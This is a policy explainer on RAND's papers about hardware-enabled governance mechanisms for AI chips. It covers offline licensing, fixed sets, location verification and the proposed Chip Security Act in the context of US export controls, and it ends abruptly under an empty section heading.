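# RAND on hardware-enabled governance of AI chips and on compute export policy

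## The three RAND papers and the export controls behind them

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips. Companies need a licence to send them to China and many other countries from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institution, published three papers on how to keep exported chips away from users the rules exclude. Two concern security features in the chips. The other explains the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 BIS rule, since abandoned, that relied heavily on the companies that run the chips in data centres.

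### Why AI chips need an export licence

The controls date from 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified them by citing the Chinese government's uses of advanced chips and supercomputers, including military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, design calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS decided to review most applications to export such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which means it is likely to refuse them.

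BIS already kept an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters could not freely supply, including 28 Chinese organisations of particular concern. But some older controls applied only when an American supplier knew of a forbidden use, and BIS thought China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made such uses harder to spot. BIS made this point about Americans who help Chinese firms manufacture chips, but it also partly explains why the new chip controls depend on the product and the destination as well as on whether the customer is listed.

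The rule also covers chips made outside the United States. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item can fall under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software. Without these rules, the controls would not cover most of the chips they target, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips that Nvidia, the leading US designer, sells.

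A year later BIS revised the controls in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several more groups of countries, with a presumption of approval for most buyers there. It also covered buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in one of a group of countries that includes China. For example, selling to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Europe requires a licence.

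### What 3A090 and 4A090 cover

BIS sorts controlled goods into ten categories and five product groups on its Commerce Control List. *What is an ECCN?*, a guide from the agency, explains that exporters match a product's technical characteristics to an entry on the list. Each entry has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The 2022 rule created several ECCNs, including 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers, assemblies and components that contain them. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip now commonly used as a unit for counting AI computing power, falls under 3A090 when sold singly, while a server containing eight H100s falls under 4A090. Since 2023, nine other entries have had a ".z" paragraph for products that belong under those entries, for example as encryption equipment, but reach the same performance as products under 3A090 or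 4A090.

"High-performance" has an exact meaning here. The regulation uses a number called total processing performance (TPP), which Compute Law Blog sets out as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, summed over all the chip's processing units. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The score also includes the bit length, which is the size of the numbers, because otherwise a chip would score higher just for working with shorter, less precise ones.

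The fastest version of the H100 performs about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,800. (The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many operations per second on them.) The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold in paragraph 3A090.a, which Export Compliance Daily reported as 4,800 when BIS introduced it.

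A chip also falls under 3A090.a if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. BIS added this test to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a few restricted ones. The H100, at about 814 square millimetres, has a density of around 19, so it meets this test too.

BIS set these thresholds in 2023 to close a gap in its October 2022 controls. After October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", a BIS phrase quoted in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 2023 revision covered two of these chips, the A800 and H800. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's TPP. *The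 H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, put the H20 about 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at inference, which means running a trained model. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, which TPP does not measure.

BIS has since relaxed its licensing policy and, in doing so, added a memory criterion. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved some applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change applies, subject to conditions, to commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H100 is below both limits, so on these numbers it still needs a licence, but an application to export it to China need no longer face a presumption of denial. *A Changing Export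 Control Landscape* (2026), a memo on the change from the Institute for Security and Technology, raises the question of what the controls are ultimately meant to achieve and how to measure their success. That matters for the RAND papers because the value of any enforcement tool depends on which exports the government still wants to stop.

### What BIS can see after export

Before a shipment, a licence applicant must give BIS a purchase order or equivalent contract and the total TPP of the goods, under the regulations as they stood in August 2026, which CustomsMobile reproduces. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered.

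The Commerce Department knows much less about chips after they are delivered. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that neither exporters nor department officials could reliably tell what became of them. Moving an exported chip to a place or user that the rules do not allow is called diversion. For example, a buyer in a permitted country can resell its servers to a broker, who ships them on to China. The Entity List is a slow remedy for diversion. Tao Burga, who co-wrote the working paper, points out that a shell company takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to uncover it and get it listed.

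A user also does not need to own a chip, or be in the same country as one, to train a model on it. Suppose a company in a permitted country buys a thousand H100s under a valid licence, installs them and rents them out over the internet. A developer in China could open an account through an intermediary and train a model on them. The chips would stay where they were installed, and the buyer would be who it said it was. The licence governed the delivery of the hardware, so BIS can learn little from it about who logs in a year later.

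*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates three things an enforcement agency might want to check: whether a chip is still where it should be, whether the people who acquire or access its computing power are legitimate, and what they use it for. Diversion is mainly a problem of location, but knowing exactly where every chip is would not solve the problem of remote rental, which concerns who uses the chips and for what.

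### Control at the chip and control through the operator

The RAND papers deal with two places where a government could apply control after export, one of which is the chip. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a security feature in an AI chip or related hardware that enforces or helps enforce rules on how the chip may be used. RAND's 2024 working paper discusses two HEMs. Offline licensing lets a chip work only while it holds a valid licence, and the fixed set prevents chips from joining a large cluster.

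Such a feature is appealing because it goes wherever the chip goes, so it can constrain a smuggler who would never fill in a form. But the smuggler also has physical possession of the chip and can take as long as they like to defeat the feature. A chip can perhaps supply evidence of where it is or what it connects to, but nothing in it identifies the customer behind a rented account.

The other place is the data-centre operator, the company that runs the chips and uses or rents out their computing power. Cloud providers are the main example. An operator has customer names, payment records and usage logs, and it can close an account. BIS can attach conditions to its approval of an operator and withdraw that approval if the operator breaks them. The Diffusion Framework took this approach and let operators seek approval in advance. But the approach depends on the operator's honesty and competence,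 and it does nothing about chips that never reach an approved operator.

The two approaches address different failures, so they are not competing alternatives. A HEM is most useful against an owner whom the government does not trust and may not know about, while operator rules are most useful when the owner is known and the doubt is about its customers.

Lawmakers have recently shown more interest in controls on the chip itself. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require "chip security mechanisms" in products under 3A090 and 4A090 before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists periodic location checks as one possible form, and raises the question of whether such technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. The bill was still before Congress in late April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not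 the best bargaining chip* (2026). There is also still interest in controls on the buyer. According to press reports summarised by Fudan University, BIS prepared a draft that would have tied licensing to how much computing power a company wanted to acquire, but withdrew it in early 2026 before issuing it.

### The three papers and their standing

The earliest paper is *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Everett Smith, Lennart Heim, Prateek Puri, Michael Vermeer and Zev Winkelman, which RAND published on 18 January 2024. The 81-page paper introduces hardware-enabled governance mechanisms (HEMs), considers which export-control aims they could serve, and reviews the threats to them, the routes of attack and the possible protections. Its subtitle refers to "technical solutions to exempt items" that would otherwise fall under the export classifications 3A090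 and 4A090. A chip with the right safeguards built in might avoid a classification that its performance would otherwise trigger, so HEMs would be a way to sell more chips as well as to police them.

This is a working paper. RAND has a separate series of research reports, all of which undergo "rigorous peer review", according to a notice in one of them, *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025). The working paper comes with no such assurance. Its conclusions are those of seven named researchers at an early stage of a new subject, and readers should judge them by the technical reasoning behind them.

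The second item records a virtual workshop that RAND held in April 2024, three months after the working paper came out. Kulp, Siu and Heim wrote up the proceedings, which RAND published on 12 June 2025. People often mistake the working paper for this report because both are about HEMs, Kulp and Heim contributed to both, and the paper and the workshop date from the same year. Unlike the working paper, the proceedings report what 13 experts thought of HEMs, including how feasible they found them. When a participant calls something practical or insecure, that is the participant's opinion and not a RAND finding, and 13 people are too few to represent the chip industry or security researchers at large. The proceedings came out after the Diffusion Framework, but the participants spoke about nine months before it existed.

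Kulp also co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which covers similar topics and cites the working paper. The 2025 paper does not count as a fourth in the series because it has a disclaimer that its views are not RAND's.

Heim wrote the remaining paper alone. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) appeared on 14 January 2025, the same month as the rule it explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was to regulate "the global diffusion" of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. It expanded the existing controls on the top tier of 3A090 and 4A090 products and added controls on the weights of certain models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Heim summarises the rule's features and then argues that the government was using computing power to shape where AI develops.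 The paper belongs to RAND's Expert Insights series, which RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes as offering "perspectives on timely policy issues". Heim writes the introduction in the first person, and the paper is best read as one specialist's analysis of a rule that nobody had yet seen in operation. Heim's remarks in interviews are a separate source and carry less weight than the paper.

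Heim is an author of all three papers and Kulp of two, so any agreement among the papers partly reflects the same people's views.

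## How a chip could enforce its own export terms, and how secure that would be

Of the two mechanisms in RAND's 2024 working paper, offline licensing limits how long an owner can use a chip without new permission, and the fixed set limits how many chips an owner can connect.

### Offline licensing

The licence in this scheme is a small digital file that the chip reads, separate from the export licence a seller gets from BIS. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip can check the file without an internet connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that Kulp and colleagues divided the scheme into three parts: the licence, a meter that records how much work the chip has done, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip once the licence runs out. The meter could record elapsed time, energy, multiply-accumulate operations or data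 transfers to memory. The choice of measure affects what a regulator can limit. For example, heavy traffic between chips is a sign of training or inference spread over many of them, while energy use shows only how hard a chip is working.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, turned the idea into a specific design. The issuer is a regulator with a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign licences. Each chip stores the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. The process then runs as follows:

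1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's ID number, along with whatever the regulator wants to know about the owner, the chip's location or its purpose. For chips kept off the internet, an email would do.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs and returns a licence for that one chip. The licence has a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.
3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the ID number is its own, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used. If a check fails, the chip refuses to compute and requests a new licence.
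4. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's speed, it would last about six and a half days.

An unlicensed chip does nothing in Petrie's design, but in RAND's it falls back to 1 per cent of its computing performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain chip features. The basic idea therefore already works in the market, although cheating Intel only saves a customer a fee, while evading an export control gives it computing power it could not legally buy.

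Suppose a chip on a 30-day licence performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the H100's peak rate on 16-bit numbers. It can do about 10^21 operations before renewal. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. A run of that size would take 25,000 such chips about 116 days, so each chip would need four licences. If the issuer refused the first renewal, the run would be about a quarter done, and the rest would take more than 23 years at 1 per cent speed.

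One 30-day licence for each of the 25,000 chips permits 2.6 × 10^25 operations in total, and the issuer cannot control how the owner uses them. Shorter licences would tighten control but require more paperwork. Petrie also warns that a chip may have secure memory for only tens or hundreds of licence records over its lifetime.

Petrie does not name an issuer but thinks chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence, because they have a commercial interest in avoiding bad publicity from refusals. They could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved. For buyers abroad, the larger worry is that the issuer can switch off their data centres. Ansari considers this political objection the main obstacle to remote disablement. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp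 and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder version in which designated chips on the owner's side grant the licences and an outside party can see every request but cannot refuse one.

### The fixed set

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so limiting communication between chips limits training. In a fixed set, the supplier ships a selected group of chips, called a pod, with permission to communicate with one another at full speed. On Nvidia's hardware, this traffic would run over NVLink, the company's fast chip-to-chip connection. The chips limit communication with anything outside the pod to a much lower speed. They also check for unauthorised changes, such as altered software or an extra chip, and stop working if they find one.

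A fixed set needs no renewals, so the owner does not depend on a foreign regulator after the purchase. That should make the set easier to sell abroad, but it also means the regulator cannot revise its decision later.

The fast links exist today, but the enforced limit on outside traffic does not, and Ansari classes on-chip limits of this kind as speculative. It is hard to decide where to put the check, because a chip or network switch can detect only the devices directly connected to it, while cluster-management software can monitor the whole network but may be easier for an owner to tamper with. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, so the owner needs a secure way to admit replacements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses a more flexible alternative, in which chips identify one another cryptographically and a regulator can raise or lower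 the number that may connect, but this again gives the regulator continuing power over the owner.

The same 10^26-operation run that takes 116 days on about 25,000 chips would take about 31 years on a fixed set of 256 of the same chips. But an owner with 98 such sets would again have about 25,000 chips, so the limit works only if the slow links between sets prevent them from training one model together.

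That assumption is now weaker. In conventional training, chips combine their results after every step. Newer methods let each group of chips work on its own copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that one project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised once every 38 minutes.

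Ansari mentions a proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comment, to limit traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The parameters of a 10-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up 20 gigabytes. One link at that limit would carry them in roughly 20 seconds, less than 1 per cent of 38 minutes, so the cap would hardly slow a run of that kind.

It is unclear whether these methods would work for the most advanced models, which are much larger. BIS could also set a far lower cap, but owners need outside connections for ordinary tasks such as loading data and saving a model's progress. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs and still permit legitimate high-performance computing. Without that analysis, it is hard to say what a fixed set would prevent. Offline licensing has less of this problem, because each chip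 needs its licence however it is connected.

### Exemption in return for built-in limits

The exemption in the working paper's subtitle would give chipmakers an alternative to designing weaker chips for China, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. The buyer would get a full-performance chip with a built-in feature that restricts how long the chip runs or how many chips work together. Petrie thinks chipmakers might adopt offline licensing because it could let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise block.

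Others have since proposed versions of the same bargain. In December 2024, CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise to exempt exported hardware with those features from new restrictions. This offer is more cautious than the one in RAND's subtitle because it protects chipmakers from future controls while leaving existing ones in place. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and offline licensing as possible mechanisms, and suggests that BIS phase in compliance because some features may need years of research.

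*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp co-wrote, cautions that governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before lifting existing controls as part of such a bargain, and would probably still want several layers of defence. A smaller gain, which the paper considers more feasible, is that BIS might not need to extend controls to countries that smugglers use as transit points.

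A HEM needs much better security when BIS exempts a chip because of it than when it is an extra safeguard on permitted exports. Little is lost if it fails on a chip that BIS would have let the buyer have anyway, but if it fails on an exempted chip, the buyer gets exactly what the control was meant to withhold.

The fixed set also does little to restrict inference. An owner of 98 sets could not easily train one very large model but could run many copies of an existing one, and the argument over the H20 showed that US policymakers may care about that too. The exemption is also worth less to chipmakers whenever they can get an ordinary licence for the same chip, which BIS's January 2026 change made more likely for some sales to China.

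### What needs protection, and from whom

How secure a HEM needs to be depends on who owns the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides owners into three groups, following an earlier report by Aarne and colleagues. The first, which probably includes established cloud companies, would spend little on defeating a HEM and would be very afraid of discovery. The second would spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught. The third, which includes military laboratories using smuggled chips, would spend heavily and not care who found out.

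Today's chips were not designed with the third group in mind. The H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), has security features that protect cloud customers who share hardware, but RAND noted, in a passage Ansari quotes, that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A HEM has to guard against the chip's owner, who has physical access to it.

The table sets out the main things a designer would have to protect. Firmware here means the low-level software that runs the chip.

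| What needs protection | What could happen if it fails | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer's private key | Someone else could produce licences that chips accept | Secure storage; signatures from several regulators |
| The chip's own key and ID number | One chip could pass for another | A key that the owner cannot read and an ID that the owner cannot change |
| Firmware | The chip could run without checking its licence | Secure boot, which accepts only firmware the manufacturer has signed; rollback protection, which rejects outdated versions |
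| Counters and the record of used licences | The chip could do more work than its licence allows | Several counters that must agree; memory that the owner cannot rewrite |
| The physical package | The owner could reach all the parts inside the chip | Seals that show tampering; enclosures that erase keys or disable the chip |

Petrie, following Kulp and colleagues, gives priority to attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. An attack that needs expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip is much less useful to someone training a large model. Firmware therefore needs particular care, because if the manufacturer signs a flawed version, any chip that has not moved to a later version remains vulnerable, however good its physical protection.

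Strong protective enclosures make chips harder to cool and repair, and they can give false alarms. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 25,000 chips would have about seven a day. That might be tolerable if an alarm paused the chip, but not if it destroyed the chip.

RAND's protections are meant to make circumvention gradually more expensive rather than impossible. The working paper concluded that "more research is needed" before anyone could rely on HEMs to stay secure in an adversary's hands.

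### Existing counters and the time needed for better ones

The H100 already has some of the necessary hardware. RAND pointed out that the chip has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic over its various connections. A designer could add logic that compares these counts with the maximum in a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip but also the weakest against a determined owner. Engineers included the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so their readings are only as trustworthy as the firmware. This makes them more suitable for metering a cooperative data centre than for restricting a smuggler.

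Petrie accepts some of this weakness in exchange for a firmware design that could be deployed quickly. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has secure boot, rollback protection and some secure memory. On that basis, Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that companies could deploy it within a year. These figures are rough, and Petrie had no access to Nvidia's internal designs. A firmware update could also reach chips already sold, and BIS could make installing it a condition of future purchases. But someone who already has smuggled chips has no reason to install it.

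Stronger designs need new hardware. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposed moving the licence check into the chip's own circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each control some essential part of the chip, so that defeating one would achieve little. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would equal about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough if each block must also be protected against physical attacks. In another design, a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure supervises everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to defend, but all the security then depends on one component, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. According to Ansari, no one had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack as of April 2026.

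The usual estimate of how long this would take comes from a 2024 CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues, which proposed a hardened security module that would block a chip if it lacked valid firmware or, where required, an up-to-date licence. Ansari cites the report's estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years, so if a firm started in December 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

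By then the United States may have less power to impose them. It can influence the design of nearly all advanced chips only because a few companies in allied countries make them. Ansari suggests this leverage could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are guesses, but they make it plausible that a secure HEM would arrive too late to matter much.

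### Whether the hardware can be secure enough

The most negative assessment comes from RAND's own researchers. Baker and colleagues, including Kulp and Heim, interviewed 18 experts for a 2025 working paper on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. The paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, concluded that verification through on-chip features faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges".

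Their case rests partly on the industry's record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying hardware. iPhones are a better example, as Apple's restrictions on them are much harder to bypass than they were in the early 2010s. But the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Many also favoured a separate area of the chip reserved for security, which Nvidia's AI chips lack.

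Other problems would remain even if companies improved their practices. Security can reduce performance or delay a release, and customers pay for performance. Manufacturers can often fix firmware after a sale but usually cannot fix a flaw in the circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues worry that a state may distrust the companies that design and make the other side's chips. This is a serious problem for an agreement between the United States and China, but less serious for export controls, where the US government wants to control chips that an American company designed. Their concern about chips in an untrusted owner's building applies fully to export controls. They also allow that existing features might turn out to be secure enough despite these problems.

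They suggest moving some of the checking to separate devices, such as monitors on network cables or power supplies. Engineers could design these for security alone and fit them to existing data centres. For export controls, though, separate devices lack the main advantage of a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM), because a smuggler can take the chip and leave the monitor behind.

Ansari sets a lower standard for success than making a HEM impossible to defeat. Breaking it should cost companies and well-funded private groups more than complying. States can afford to break almost anything, so for them it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence for an inspector to find. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has interfered with nuclear safeguards.

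This seems right for owners who accept inspections, such as a data-centre company in a third country that wants to keep buying American chips. It does not help with chips that have already reached a Chinese military laboratory, because no US inspector will see them. For those chips, the case for HEMs depends on the cost of tampering. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically open and modify thousands of chips one at a time, which is plausible for attacks that require work on each chip. But whoever finds a flaw in the firmware or shared design may be able to use it on every chip of that model. Many of the failures that Baker and colleagues cite were flaws in a product's design or software, so a HEM with excellent physical protection could still fail across a whole generation of chips.

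## What the workshop experts thought feasible, and how those views have held up

RAND prepared for its April 2024 workshop with a round of interviews. The 13 participants came from the AI and chip industries, civil society and government, and in three activities they considered whether four possible HEMs were technically and politically feasible. (A separate workshop, in August 2024, was the basis for *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.)

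### The participants' views

According to RAND's summary, participants thought no single mechanism could enforce every rule on chip use. A feature that detects diversion, for example, may be useless against remote rental. Some uses are also hard to tell apart inside a chip. A meter that counts operations cannot distinguish a weapons simulation from a weather forecast when both use the same arithmetic.

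The workshop experts also thought simpler designs might be more secure. Every extra function adds code and connections, which creates more places for flaws.

Participants considered narrow designs more feasible than broad ones, which carry greater risks of security failures and misuse. Offline licensing is a broad design because anyone who holds the signing key, including someone who stole it, could shut down a customer's data centre. A feature that only reports a chip's location is narrower. If it fails, the regulator loses track of the chip, but the chip keeps working.

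The summary also says HEMs may be suitable as conditions of international sales and investment deals. A government has the most influence over foreign buyers before their chips arrive, and a company that badly wants a large shipment may accept a feature it would resist later.

Thirteen experts are too few to show how common a view is. If ten of them had agreed on some point, and the 13 had been a random sample of everyone with relevant expertise, the share of all such experts who agreed could still plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 95 per cent. The workshop is more useful as a guide to what people from different sectors took seriously. The experts' views on feasibility were partly predictions, and more than two years later there is some evidence to check them against.

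### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Location verification is a good test of the preference for narrow, simple designs, because it involves checking only where a chip is. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) favoured measuring how quickly a chip replies to a message, rather than using satellite positioning. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and that owners can fake them.

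A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with its own secret key so that another device cannot answer for it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It may be much closer, because processing and indirect cable routes add to the delay.

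Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, although the chip could still be in Singapore or western Indonesia. More landmarks would narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

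Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that location can be verified to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That corresponds to an error of a third of a millisecond in the signal's round-trip time. This is too coarse to tell a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia, but it can easily tell either from one in China.

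A smuggler can slow a chip's replies, but this only makes the chip look farther away. IAPS, in its 2026 study by Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald, describes two ways to make it look closer. One is to use private fibre and fast connections, which could fool a regulator who had set the time limit by ordinary internet speeds. But even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal can travel only 1,500 kilometres each way in a 10-millisecond round trip, so Hainan would still be too far. The other is to take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements. The distance limit does not apply to this method, or to extracting a chip's key and putting it in a device in Singapore.

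This complicates the participants' view that simpler designs may be more secure. The chip does little, but the system also depends on servers that an attacker might reach without touching the chip. Their view that narrow designs are more feasible has held up better. IAPS reports that a rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100.

### What the timing misses

In September 2026, CSET published its own assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, which compared methods of finding chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET favours a central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to investigate anything suspicious. It expects this to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention.

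IAPS is somewhat more positive. It considers six ways to check a chip's location and rates only timed replies as both highly effective and non-invasive. It estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The two may be pricing different things, because the IAPS figures cover only firmware and servers, while CSET's system also needs inspectors and someone to keep track of where each chip belongs.

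Those records are essential because a genuine reply from Thailand is of little use to BIS if nobody knows whether the chip should be there. CSET therefore wants a single body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) to know each chip's intended location, even after several resales. It also recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

Even with good records, a chip can reply only once it is installed and connected to a network, so there are no replies to time if a smuggler diverts a crate on its way to the data centre. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which relays a Reuters report, says US authorities have addressed some of these cases by hiding tracking devices in servers they thought smugglers were likely to divert.

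A smuggler could also keep a chip off the internet permanently. The missing replies would be grounds for suspicion but would not show where the chip was, and they could equally mean that the chip had failed or was in storage.

Timing a chip's replies does not help with remote rental either, because they arrive on time whoever is using the chip. Here the participants seem clearly right that no single mechanism is enough. None of the ten checks IAPS describes covers location, users and purpose at once.

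### Inspections and random returns

Inspectors can see things that a timed reply cannot show, but smugglers can deceive them too. IAPS describes a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved filling a facility with non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the real ones. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. IAPS recommends that inspectors test whether equipment works, and notes that a powered-on chip could prove its identity cryptographically, which would be harder to fake than a sticker.

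Another option is to ask the owner to send in randomly chosen chips, identified by serial number. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which leaves little time to retrieve them from another country. If a buyer had diverted 100 of its 1,000 chips and BIS requested 20 at random, there would be about an 88 per cent chance that at least one was missing. Data centres already replace failed chips, so IAPS does not expect the requests to be much of a burden, although embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

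IAPS rates these requests as highly effective too, and they need no new feature in the chip. The main advantage of timed replies is that a regulator can keep using them cheaply as the number of chips grows. This matters because, according to IAPS, BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. IAPS doubts that even the $450 million requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. It would like private auditors to do some of the work, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

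### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, as IAPS notes. Under the committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from the bill becoming law to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable".

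Such a mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Timed replies and periodic on-site audits would both qualify, so the bill would not necessarily put anything new in a chip. Rehman reads the bill to mean that Commerce would choose among the methods. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes a bill under which companies would choose and Commerce could require more. CSET recommends letting companies choose at first so they can test different methods.

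Who chooses could matter a great deal, because a company might prefer periodic audits simply for their familiarity. But Rehman points out that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first.

The committee's version also requires reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This would help with chips that stop replying, because investigators would at least hear about them. Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, but any stronger one might not come until December 2030. Rehman notes that the original 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement.

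Supporters have tried to keep the bill narrow. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Offline licensing would go well beyond what the bill requires.

Foreign buyers may still worry that a narrow mechanism will later be expanded. The 2024 IAPS paper suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow chips in restricted places. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes China's cyber regulator citing claims that Nvidia's chips already had location tracking and remote shutdown. CSIS warned that a badly calibrated bill could erode the trust that US chip companies depend on abroad. A narrow mechanism therefore carries less risk of misuse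 only if buyers believe it will stay narrow.

### Whether chipmakers can do it

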